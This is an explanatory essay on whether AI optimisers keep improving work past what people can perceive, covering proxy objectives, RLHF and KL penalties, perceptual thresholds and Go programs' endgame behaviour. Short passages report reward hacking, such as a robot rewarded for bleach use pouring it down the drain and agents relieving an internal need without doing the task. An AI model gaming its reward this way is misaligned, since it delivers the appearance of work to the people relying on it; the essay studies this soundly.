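# Would an AI keep improving its work beyond what people can perceive?

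## The question and what its answer depends on

A robot has cleaned a room, and the owner can find nothing left to clean, but some dirt remains, such as dust on top of the wardrobe and bacteria on the door handle. Would the robot keep cleaning? The same question arises for any artificial intelligence (AI) system that people train or instruct to do a task well. Once its work is good enough, people can no longer tell a good result from a slightly better one, and it is not obvious whether anything then pushes the work further, or in which direction.

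One answer is that improvement has a natural end. The pseudonymous blogger inertia argues this in a February 2025 post, *What AI Can Do*, using the example of a cleaning robot. Past some point, which inertia calls a "hidden plateau", the room cannot look any cleaner, and if nobody can tell 99.9% clean from 100% clean, the last 0.1% is meaningless. The post compares this to expensive audio equipment, where most listeners hear no difference beyond a certain fidelity. A robot that kept cleaning might even do harm, by running day and night or by using harsher chemicals on dirt that bothers no one.

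Much of this is right about what is worth doing, but it leaves open what a machine would do. As inertia partly concedes, the robot might clean constantly because in its model no room ever counts as finished. The opposing view starts from that possibility. An optimiser is any process that keeps changing something so that it scores higher, and the owner's eyesight affects what it does only if eyesight affects the score. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that even an agent whose only goal is that a certain car be red could spend extra effort making it more certain that the car is red.

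The answer depends largely on what the score measures. True quality is how good the work is by the standard its users care about, whether or not they can see it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an office-cleaning robot to show why training rarely measures true quality directly. The robot's designers might want to know how happy the user would be after examining the office in detail for a few hours. That would take too long for every training example, so the designers use a quicker check, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether the floor has visible dirt on it. This kind of substitute is called a proxy objective, the measurable score that the optimiser raises in place of true quality.

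What the robot does depends on which proxy it is scored on. Suppose the score is 1 when a camera at head height finds no dirt and 0 otherwise. The spotless room already has the top score, so more scrubbing adds nothing. If the score instead rises as the weight of dust in the room falls, more scrubbing keeps raising the score long after the owner has stopped noticing, and the room really does get cleaner. Amodei and colleagues describe a worse proxy, in which a designer notices that successful cleaning goes along with heavy use of bleach and rewards the use of bleach. The robot can raise that score by pouring bleach down the drain, though the owner sees the same spotless room in all three cases.

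A proxy can also fail more subtly, by ranking outcomes in the wrong order. In an example from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a robot has three rooms to clean, with the attic worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3. Cleaning only the kitchen (3) is better than cleaning both the attic and the bedroom (2.5), but a score that counted clean rooms would rank the pair higher. In this example, optimising the proxy can mislead the robot in this way exactly when the proxy and the true reward rank some two outcomes in opposite orders. A tie on the proxy doesn't count as a reversal, which matters because a score may well give the same result for two pieces of work separated by an invisible margin, a difference too small for people to detect.

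### What is doing the optimising

In AI, "optimising" can mean adjusting a model through training, searching many candidates for the best one, or pursuing goals as a trained agent does. "A reason to continue" means something different in each case.

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training scores the network's output and computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how fast and in which direction the score would change if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. This continues to change the parameters as long as the gradient isn't zero, even if no person notices the improvement. Where the score is flat, the gradient is zero and the parameters stop changing, even if the work could still get much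 better.

A search does not change the model. In best-of-N sampling, the simplest version, the model writes N answers to the same request, a scoring function rates them, and the system returns the one with the highest rating. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, which use extra computation on a single answer. The reason to continue a search is that another candidate might outscore the best one so far. The highest-rated answer wins whether it leads by a thousandth of a point or by ten points. If all the candidates tie, the choice is arbitrary and drawing more of them gains nothing.

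An agent is a trained model that itself steers towards outcomes. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish the training process, which they call the base optimiser, from a trained model that runs its own search, guided by an internal objective, which they call a mesa-optimiser. A bottle cap serves a purpose without being an optimiser. It keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap itself does not search. A mesa-optimiser's objective need not match the one used in training. If every door in the training mazes happens to be red, training can produce an agent that heads for doors or one that heads for red things, and both would get the same score.

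Once training is over, Hubinger and colleagues point out, the model's actions no longer depend on the training objective at all. An agent therefore has a reason to continue when it ranks some outcome within its reach above the present one, and no gradient or human rating need come into it. (Whether trained agents actually pursue the reward they were trained on is a matter of dispute.)

These categories overlap in practice. Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, draws a related distinction between selection, which can try many options and keep the best, and control, which gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile is a controller, and each move it makes affects which moves are available later. Demski treats the two as loose clusters and stresses that one often contains the other. A chess program has one game to play but searches through many moves before each turn, and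 effective controllers are very often produced by a search. A cleaning robot could easily combine all of these processes. Gradients shape its network in the factory, the network compares several cleaning plans, and the robot then carries one out on a real floor. A score that has levelled off in the factory is therefore not evidence that the finished robot will stop cleaning.

### How human judgement becomes a score

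Nobody can write down a formula that scores how good an essay is or how clean a room feels. Developers of language models instead learned how to score work from people's judgments, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert illustrates it with a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The reward is the same at 69 degrees as at 70, so there is no extra reward for hitting the target exactly. Over many trials the thermostat settles on a rule, such as heating when the room is below 70. This rule is called its policy, and it gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. With a language model, the situation is the user's request and the action is a complete answer,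 so the policy is the model itself, which gives each possible answer a probability.

RLHF has three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow requests. Next they collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model on them, using a statistical method that turns comparisons into scores. The reward model is a second network that takes a request and an answer and returns one number. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, people picked the best of four responses. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI system described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people ranked between four and nine responses at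 a time. Lambert reports that the InstructGPT project used 33,000 requests for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

In the final step, the reward model replaces the human rater and gives every answer a score. It will often give slightly different scores to two answers that no rater could tell apart, and training will act on that difference whether or not it reflects quality.

RLHF is also now only one of several stages in the training recipes that Lambert describes for 2026. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as checking the answer to a mathematics problem, supplies the score. Human perception plays no direct part in that score.

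### The usual training objective and its solution

It might seem that the final step should simply make the reward as high as possible. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what goes wrong. The policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer, or divides it among several if they tie for the top. That would be so even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In practice, models trained this way lose fluency and variety and begin to repeat themselves. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

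objective = expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ the policy it started as. The expected reward is the average score of the answers that π would produce. KL (for Kullback–Leibler) divergence is a measure of how far π has moved from π₀:

KL(π, π₀) = sum over all answers y of π(y) × log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The KL divergence is the average, over the answers the new policy gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. It is zero when nothing has changed and large when the new policy often gives answers that the old one would almost never have given. The number β sets how much extra reward justifies a given amount of divergence. The InstructGPT team added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the proxy score rises while true quality stalls or falls. According to Lambert, most implementations of RLHF still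 use it in 2026.

This objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

The best policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the answer's reward, and divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one. At the best policy, the reward minus β times the log-ratio must be the same for every answer, since otherwise one could raise the objective by moving a little probability from an answer where this quantity is lower to one where it is higher. Solving that condition for π gives the formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation formally and describes the result as the starting policy, preserved but tilted exponentially by the reward. The formula is much older than language models. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026)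 recounts, physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists had derived it by the mid-2000s, before researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

For example, suppose the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a slightly better one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the better one higher by 0.1. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by e, about 2.7, which raises its share to 23%. With β at 0.02, the factor is about 148 and the share is 94%. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the share stays at 10% for any β.

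A score gap of 0.1 moves the policy equally far whether or not a person could tell the two answers apart. The objective still has a stopping point. With β at 0.1, switching entirely to the better answer would add 0.09 to the expected reward and 0.23 to the penalty, so the best policy goes only part of the way, even though a higher-scoring answer is still available. Real training only approximates this solution, and a network may be unable to represent it exactly. But the stopping point depends on β, the starting model and the differences in score. The limits of human perception affect it only to the extent that they shaped the scores.

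For both the language model and the robot, the answer depends first on whether the score still changes once the work has passed the perceptual threshold, the smallest difference that people detect at a stated rate under a stated test. (For an agent with its own goals, its ranking of outcomes takes the place of the score.) If the score stops changing there, it gives no reason to keep improving the work. If it still changes, the answer also depends on whether it changes with true quality, as the weight of dust does, or separately from it, as in the bleach example.

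## What it means for people not to perceive a difference

Psychologists have been measuring how small a difference people can notice since the nineteenth century. Ernst Heinrich Weber, a German anatomist, had people compare lifted weights and found that the smallest change they noticed was a roughly constant fraction of the weight they were already holding. Psychologists call this smallest change the just noticeable difference, and Weber's law describes how it grows:

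ΔI / I = k

Here I is the starting intensity, ΔI is the just noticeable difference and k is a constant for the kind of sensation. If k were 2%, a person would notice 2 grams added to 100 grams but would need 20 grams added to a kilogram. The law holds fairly well for the brightness of lights and for the loudness and pitch of sounds. Above 1,000 hertz, listeners notice a change in pitch of about 0.6%. The law breaks down near the limits of perception, which is where nearly finished work tends to be. When very little dust is left in a room, the test is whether the owner can see any at all.

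A just noticeable difference is a perceptual threshold, the size of difference that people notice at some chosen rate, often 50% or 75% of the time. Researchers measure it over many trials because the same person will notice a given difference on one trial and miss it on the next.

### A threshold is a rate

In a common test, which *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes, a listener hears two tones and must say which is higher. The listener has to answer even when the tones sound identical, so pure guessing gives 50% correct. The psychometric function is the curve that relates the size of the difference to the share of correct answers. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives a standard form:

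ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x)

In this formula, x is the size of the difference and ψ(x) is the share of correct answers. The guess rate γ is 0.5 when there are two options. The lapse rate λ covers mistakes unrelated to the sound, such as pressing the wrong button. F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, usually the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose F has its midpoint at 10 units and a standard deviation of 4 units, and the listener never slips. A difference of 14 units then gives 92% correct answers, 10 units gives 75%, 6 units gives 58% and 3 units gives 52%. If the researcher sets the threshold at 75%, a difference of 3 units is far below it and counts as imperceptible. But the curve has no break at 10 units, and the answers at 3 units are still slightly better than guessing.

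How little is easy to work out. A person who picks the better of two items 52% of the time will get 5.2 out of ten right on average, against 5 for guessing, and will sincerely report that the two are the same. Over n comparisons, the share of correct picks from pure guessing varies with a standard error of 0.5/√n. A researcher testing at the 5% significance level, which means accepting a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no difference, needs a result at least 1.96 standard errors away from 50%. To have 80% power, meaning to catch a real difference four times in five, the true rate must lie a further 0.84 standard errors out. The gap of 0.02 therefore has to equal 2.8 standard errors:

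0.02 = 2.8 × 0.5 / √n, so n = (1.4 / 0.02)² = 4,900

Detecting a 60% preference would take about 200 comparisons, and detecting a 51% preference would take 19,600. As long as the comparisons are independent and unbiased, enough of them will reveal any preference above 50%. No single user is likely to make thousands of careful comparisons, but a product with millions of users could collect them quickly.

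The average also hides how people differ. A result of 52% could mean that everyone picks the better item slightly more often than not, or that 4% of people hear the difference every time while the other 96% guess.

An experiment on human vision came close to this example. Work in the 1940s had shown that people whose eyes had adapted to the dark could report flashes of about five to seven photons. *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues, 2016) tested whether one was enough. Three trained subjects sat in a light-proof chamber and said which of two brief intervals had contained the light. They were right in 51.6% of the 2,420 trials in which a single photon was sent. This just missed the 5% significance level (P = 0.0545), which is unsurprising, since by the formula above a rate of 51.6% requires about 7,700 trials. Combining the result with a second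 experiment that used ordinary dim light gave P = 0.014. When the subjects said they were highly confident, they were right 60% of the time.

No subject's results were significant on their own, even after up to 20 sessions, so Tinsley and colleagues pooled the data. They estimate that only about 6% of the photons produced a signal in the eye. Someone who noticed every signal and guessed the rest would have scored about 53%. Sensitivity also changed from moment to moment. Subjects were right 56% of the time when another photon had arrived within the previous ten seconds.

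### The same recordings under different tests

Whether a difference is imperceptible therefore depends on who is judging, how many judgements they make, and the form of the test. The effect of the test's form is clearest in research on computer-generated speech, where the best systems are already hard to tell from people.

The usual measure of speech quality is the mean opinion score. Listeners hear one recording at a time and rate it on a five-point scale, and the researchers average the ratings. An alternative called MUSHRA presents several versions of a recording together, along with a high-quality reference and a lower-quality "anchor". *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) compared the two methods on four medium- to high-quality speech codecs, which are programs that compress speech. One pair of codecs differed significantly under MUSHRA but not in the five-point ratings. Another pair showed no significant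 difference under either method.

The other systems included in a test can matter even more. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started from an older test in which 304 listeners had rated 187 systems together, from crude early synthesisers to recordings of real people. By repeatedly keeping the best-rated half, they made groups of 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems. Two hundred new listeners, all native speakers of English, each rated recordings from one group. Twenty-four of them rated the smallest group, in which five of the 11 systems were real human speech.

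In the older test, no recording from those 11 systems received the lowest rating of 1, but the new listeners gave many of them a 1. This tendency to use the whole scale whatever the quality of the material is called range-equalising bias, and it lowered the score of the worst-ranked of the 11 systems by 1.28 points. Listeners kept some sense of absolute quality, since they still chose high ratings more often than low ones.

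The wider spread reflected more than noise. The top 11 systems form 55 pairs, and the older test found significant differences in two of them, while the new test found 25. Extra data explains little of this increase, because the number of ratings per system rose only from 304 to 384, but the new test had fewer pairs and so needed a milder statistical correction, which may have helped. The ranking also changed a good deal, with a rank correlation of 0.31 between the old and new scores, though the two pairs that had differed significantly before kept their order. The order of the rest had been mostly chance, because listeners in the older test also had much worse speech to rate and so gave the good systems similar scores. The test with 23 systems also found 25 significant pairs among the top 11, and Cooper and Yamagishi suggest that listeners in that test may already have found every difference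 they could perceive.

This affects a system trained on human ratings in two ways. Asking people to rate only the best work can bring back differences in score that seemed to have vanished, which gives training a signal again. And a rule such as "stop when the average rating reaches 4.5" isn't a fixed standard, because the same work scores lower when it is rated alongside better work. The speech system Tacotron 2 may be an example. Cooper and Yamagishi note that it scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in 2022, but they caution that the tests differed in too many ways to compare directly.

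More recent work has found the same problems at the top of the scale. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for reviewers of scientific papers, says that the basic opinion test is saturated, meaning that scores bunch near the top and no longer separate the systems. It warns reviewers not to treat "no significant difference" as proof that two systems are equivalent, and notes that side-by-side comparisons or deliberately difficult sentences can reveal differences that ordinary ratings miss.

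In *TTSDS2*, Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell (2025) tested 20 text-to-speech systems released between 2022 and 2024. The developers of three of these systems had reported scores on a par with human speech, and those of four others had reported higher scores than human speech. For the new test, 200 listeners gave more than 11,000 ratings, covering audiobooks, noisy recordings, YouTube videos and children's speech. Real speech averaged 3.70 out of 5 and the best system 3.41, so the earlier claims of parity did not hold in this test.

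But the side-by-side part of the same study gave a different result. Listeners compared each system directly with real speech on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means no preference. One system, Vevo, scored 0.08 with a margin of error of 0.18, which is a tie, although its individual rating of 3.36 was well below that of real speech. Direct comparison is usually the more sensitive method, but here it did not show a gap that appeared in the individual ratings. Whether people can tell Vevo from a human therefore depends on the test, even for one set of listeners.

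### Many invisible steps

A can look the same as B, and B the same as C, even though A looks different from C. The economic theory of preference long assumed that indifference is transitive, meaning that someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped that assumption because people cannot discriminate perfectly between options.

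Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's example. Take someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and prepare 401 cups, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but will clearly prefer the first to the last. Luce called the resulting kind of ordering a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later showed that, for a finite set of options, a semiorder amounts to a utility function u with a fixed threshold δ:

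a person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ

Suppose that utility falls evenly as the sugar increases and that δ corresponds to half a cube, or 50 steps. The drinker cannot tell cup 50 from cup 51 by tasting one after the other. But cup 0 tastes the same as cup 50 and better than cup 51, so a third cup reveals the difference. (The sharp cut-off is a simplification. With real drinkers the share of correct answers would rise gradually, as in the psychometric function.)

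The result of a review therefore depends on what the reviewer compares. If a person compares each new version of an AI system's work only with the previous one, they could miss 400 small improvements in a row, or 400 small losses. Comparing the latest version with the original would show the total change in either case.

The philosopher Warren Quinn turned this into a puzzle about rational choice in 1990. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the high ones are excruciating. Each week he can try all the settings before deciding whether to move up one permanently for $10,000. Every step seems worth taking, since it brings money and no extra pain that he can feel. His preferences form a cycle,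 because if he takes every step, he ends up with $10 million but in such agony that he would rather have stayed at 0.

The puzzle also works in reverse, for improvements. Suppose the man starts at setting 1,000 and can pay a dollar for each step down. No single step brings relief he can feel. If an unfelt gain is worth nothing, he should refuse every offer and remain in agony, even though $1,000 would end the pain.

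One reply is that the wearer can perceive the steps, though only over many trials. Tenenbaum and Raffman report this argument, by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Suppose the wearer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain each time. Since the lowest and highest settings feel very different, some neighbouring settings must differ in how often he uses each description. He might call one "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4%. He should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting and weigh that against the money. This is the psychometric function again, with a gap so small that a researcher would need roughly 65,000 descriptions at each setting to detect it reliably.

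Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that this solves the puzzle. The wearer may care only about how he feels now, and the words he would use at other times don't make him feel any different now. They also give a case in which no difference is hidden. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, a smoker faces an identical choice every time, so the next cigarette is never a worse choice than the last. Their own solution applies ordinary reasoning about means and ends to what they call vague projects, which have no definite point at which they are complete. Keeping a room clean seems to be one.

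The blogger inertia's argument about the cleaning robot still holds, at least as stated. If nobody can tell the nearly clean room from a perfectly clean one, nobody can see the combined effect of all the remaining steps. Small steps add up to a visible change only when the total improvement left to make is larger than the smallest difference people can perceive.

### When an unseen gain is worth something

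Inertia concludes that such a gain is meaningless, but this also requires that a difference nobody perceives makes no difference to anybody. Whether that is true depends on the kind of unperceived difference.

Some differences that people can't perceive affect nobody. Two copies of a photograph might differ by one shade in a single pixel, or two music files might differ only in sounds too high for any human to hear. An AI is right not to work on such differences, because the effort would be wasted. But it can be hard to establish that a difference affects nobody, because the usual evidence is a test that found no difference. If people preferred one version 52% of the time, a test with 100 comparisons would fail to detect that preference more than nine times in ten.

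Other differences show up only later or over many uses. Suppose one system works 99.9% of the time and another 99.99%. Someone who uses each ten times will probably see no failures, since even the worse system has a 99% chance of working all ten times. Over a million uses, the first fails about 1,000 times and the second about 100. The gap also grows when a task has many steps that must all succeed. With 1,000 independent steps, the first system completes the task 37% of the time and the second 90%. People do experience the difference in these cases, just not in the sample they inspected, so the premise that they can't perceive it fails. The bacteria on the door handle may be a similar case, since the owner can't see them when the robot finishes but might fall ill a week later.

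Only experts or instruments can detect some differences. A patient may be unable to tell a correct dose calculation from a wrong one, but still wants the correct one, so the difference counts towards true quality. But a sound engineer might hear a flaw in a recording that would never bother its audience, and removing it would be worth nothing to them. The useful test is whether users would care about the difference or its effects if someone explained it to them.

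Experts don't detect everything equally well either. In *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026), three professional linguists checked synthetic speech for ten kinds of error, many of which the researchers had inserted deliberately. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, the linguists reached 0.82 on whether the stress fell on the right syllable but only 0.46 on whether the delivery was suitably expressive. Eight automatic evaluators, four trained to predict opinion scores and four AI models that can process audio, did not reliably catch the full range of errors. Instruments can therefore be less sensitive than people as well as more sensitive. A speech system trained against one of these evaluators could keep making mistakes that a listener would hear, because correcting them would not raise its score.

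## How the shape of an objective decides whether improvement continues

An optimiser gains from a further change to its work only if its objective values the changed work more highly, and by more than the change costs:

V(work after the change) − V(work before it) > cost of the change

Here V is the value that the objective assigns, so what people can perceive matters only if it affects V.

The shape of an objective determines where V goes flat. A score based on the weight of dust levels off only when no dust is left. The owner's approval also rises at first, but it stops rising once the remaining dust falls below the perceptual threshold. There it reaches a plateau, a range over which a score stays the same although the work still changes. A pass/fail inspection has two plateaus with a step between them, because all failing rooms get one score and all passing rooms get a higher one. A capped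 score rises with the amount of dust removed until it reaches a limit that the designer chose, which could be well short of what the owner can see or far beyond it.

Hunger resembles a capped score, since a full stomach leaves nothing to relieve. Some researchers design artificial rewards the same way, rewarding an agent for each reduction in an internal need. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) points out that these rewards add up to the need at the start minus the need at the end, so the total cannot exceed the need the agent began with. The paper also reports that, in more than one task, agents trained on such a reward learned to relieve the need directly without doing the work, because the cap limits the amount of reward but not how the agent gets it.

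### A robot that pays for its time

Suppose that a room starts with one unit of dirt and that the dirt left after t hours of cleaning is e^(−t). About 37% remains after one hour and 14% after two. Each hour of work costs c, in the same units, so c = 0.05 means that an hour costs as much as 5% of the original dirt is worth. A robot scored on the weight of dust tries to make this sum as small as possible:

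e^(−t) + c × t

At time t, the amount of dirt is falling at a rate of e^(−t) per hour, so more cleaning is worthwhile as long as e^(−t) is larger than c. The robot stops when the two are equal, at t = ln(1/c). If c is 0.05, it stops after 3.0 hours with 5% of the dirt left. If c is 0.0001, it stops after 9.2 hours with 0.01% left.

Now suppose that the owner cannot see dirt below 1%, a level the room reaches after ln(100) = 4.6 hours. A robot scored on the owner's approval gets the same score as the dust-counting robot while the dirt is visible, but every level below 1% counts as 1%. With c at 0.05, it also stops after 3.0 hours. With c at 0.0001, it stops after 4.6 hours, because further work would add a small time penalty without increasing the owner's approval. Reducing c further would not give it a reason to work longer.

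A pass/fail robot earns a reward of 1 if it gets the dirt down to 1%, and nothing otherwise. It works the full 4.6 hours this takes if the total time penalty is less than 1, which means an hourly penalty c below about 0.22. If c is higher than that, it never starts. When c is 0.05, it works longer than the dust-counting robot because it would earn nothing if it stopped early.

The table gives the hours worked under each objective. The capped score counts dust removed, up to 99.9% of the original amount.

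| Objective | c = 0.05 | c = 0.0001 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of dust | 3.0 | 9.2 | never stops |
| Owner's approval | 3.0 | 4.6 | indifferent after 4.6 |
| Pass/fail at 1% dirt | 4.6 | 4.6 | indifferent after 4.6 |
| Dust removed, capped at 99.9% | 3.0 | 6.9 | indifferent after 6.9 |

When c is 0.0001, the dust-counting robot leaves a hundredth as much dirt as the approval-seeking one, but the two rooms look identical to the owner.

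Real thresholds are gradual, so average approval across many owners would still rise slightly after 4.6 hours. A robot with little enough else to do with its time would then have a reason to keep working.

### Indifference is not stopping

When its objective doesn't penalise time and the dirt is below 1%, the approval-seeking robot gets the same score whether it stops, keeps scrubbing or lets some of the dust settle again. The objective doesn't determine which of these it does, so the outcome depends on how the robot breaks ties. That might be decided by a line of code, a habit left over from training or a random number. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), a mathematical treatment of when a program should stop deliberating and act, assumes that the program breaks ties in favour of stopping, but real programs don't have to.

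AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, had an objective of this kind. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the player with more points at the end wins. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues describe training the program with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end, so a win by half a point earned as much as a win by fifty.

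On 23 May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. It had been further ahead earlier in the game. Uberdude, writing in the Go forum thread *AlphaGo vs Ke Jie Game discussion*, described its endgame as soft and safe. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, told the press conference that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning rather than its margin. He added, as VentureBeat reported, that it therefore takes whichever path to victory it rates as most certain.

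His explanation covers moves that give up points to make the win safer. Such moves serve AlphaGo's objective, because the program is never quite sure of the result. (Arbital's *Mild optimization* notes that an uncertain agent can likewise gain by raising its chance of passing a pass/fail test.) But a program that plays only to win also gains nothing by keeping points that don't make the win safer. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) write in *SAI* that AlphaGo is known to play suboptimal moves in the endgame. They attribute this to the win/lose reward, because once the chance of winning is close to 100%, it no longer distinguishes good moves from wasteful ones.

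At each step of a simulated game, AlphaGo's search picks the move with the highest sum of an estimated value and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves given a higher probability by a network trained on human expert games, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. After many simulations, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has tried most often. If every move has the same estimated value, only the bonus separates them, so AlphaGo will tend to play whatever human experts would probably have played. If the moves are equally good but their estimates differ because of errors, those errors also affect the choice.

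Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, found a purer case of indifference in Hex, a game in which each player tries to join two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain. Hex has no points, so a player cannot trade a bigger margin for a safer win. The researchers studied a version of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, that was not rewarded in training for winning sooner. In one position the program was certain to win with correct play, and it gave nearly every move about the same value, close to the maximum. Six moves brought the end of the game closer, but the program sometimes played a useless move instead. In 100 games continued from this position, it took more moves than it needed in 49. In another position it could have won at once, but it usually favoured a move that delayed the win by a turn.

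The program could still win either way, so it was not failing at its task. It could not stop, because Hex requires a move each turn, but its objective did not reward winning sooner. A cleaning robot on a plateau can stop cleaning or even let its work get worse. The dirt could rise from 0.01% to 0.9% without changing the owner's approval, much as AlphaGo's lead over Ke Jie could shrink to half a point without changing the result.

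A plateau in an objective can cover differences that are obvious to people as well as ones they cannot perceive. Unlike the owner of the room, Go players could see what AlphaGo gave away. *Challenge Match*, Fan Hui's commentary on AlphaGo's 2016 games against the champion Lee Sedol, describes a moment in the fifth game when the program let a whole group of its stones die. Fan calls the choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, yet AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had barely changed. This is weaker evidence of indifference than the wasted moves in Hex, because it happened in the middle of the game and Fan thinks the program may have found compensation elsewhere.

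### Programs that play for the margin

If the win/lose reward causes the wasteful endgames, a program that also values the margin should play them better. Morandin and colleagues built such a program, called SAI, for a smaller 9×9 board. For each position, the network in an AlphaGo-style program estimates the chance of winning. SAI's network instead estimates the expected lead on the board, α, and a level of confidence, β. From these, SAI calculates its chance of winning if it had x bonus points:

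chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (α + x)))

With β at 1 and no bonus points, a lead of 10 gives a 99.995% chance of winning and a lead of 11 gives 99.998%. The chance keeps rising as the lead grows, but the eleventh point adds only 0.003 percentage points, which small errors in the estimates can easily hide. A search that compares those estimates may therefore be unable to detect the improvement. Morandin and colleagues compare this to the "vanishing gradient" problem, in which training stalls because the gradient has become almost zero.

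The solution is to make SAI evaluate moves as though its lead were smaller. If 10 points are subtracted, a real lead of 10 counts as a 50% chance of winning and a lead of 11 counts as 73%, so the same extra point is now worth 23 percentage points. Adjustable settings control how much of its lead SAI ignores. At one extreme it plays only to win, and at the other it treats every position as level and tries to take every point.

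In a 2020 conference version of the paper, Morandin and colleagues had the same three strong networks play with different settings. The settings applied only when a network estimated its chance of winning at more than 50%. The results below are for games the networks played as White, which moves second and gets 7.5 extra points to compensate.

| Setting | Wins against a weaker network | Average winning margin | Wins against itself | Average winning margin |
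|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays only to win | 97.2% | 7.5 | 69.2% | 8.9 |
| Ignores a little of its lead | 97.7% | 17.7 | 64.2% | 17.5 |
| Ignores much more | 90.7% | 36.2 | 52.5% | 22.4 |

Against the weaker opponent, the mild setting added about ten points to the average winning margin without reducing the number of wins. The networks already had the skill to win by more, but hadn't done so because their objective rewarded it too little. Against an equal opponent, gaining the extra points meant winning less often, which fits Hassabis's account of giving up margin for safety.

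Morandin and colleagues also compared SAI with Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on a later version of AlphaGo. They took 20 of each program's wins against the same weak opponent and removed the names. Two strong amateur players then scored the games and looked for suboptimal moves by the winner. They found none in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI won by an average of 16.0 points and Leela Zero by 6.3. But Leela Zero won 359 of 400 games against SAI with the same settings, so greater skill does not explain SAI's cleaner play.

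SAI's developers cared most about winning its matches against two human experts, one of them a professional whom it beat 3–0, so they set it to play only to win. They noticed that SAI, too, made some suboptimal moves with this setting.

A reward for the raw margin removes the plateau but can encourage risky play. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), an earlier paper from the project, warns that a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a large chance of a narrow one. For example, a move with a 30% chance of winning by 40 points and a 70% chance of losing by 5 has an average margin of 8.5 points. A program that maximises the average margin would choose it over a certain win by half a point.

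*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) describes a Go program trained to maximise its winning margin rather than just to win. In Leela Zero's practice games, a player that can win by passing has no reason to play on. That rule didn't suit the new program, which should continue for as long as it might gain another point. The program learned to play coherently, but it lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. Several times, in a balanced position, it tried for a larger margin when it could have settled for a narrow win, and lost. This may have been a direct effect of its training.

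KataGo, another Go program, has an objective between these two. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes a search objective that rewards winning and adds a smaller term for the margin. That term rises with each point near a chosen centre but flattens out far from it. The objective therefore rewards taking an easy extra point but gives little incentive to gamble on an unlikely large win.

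### What costs change

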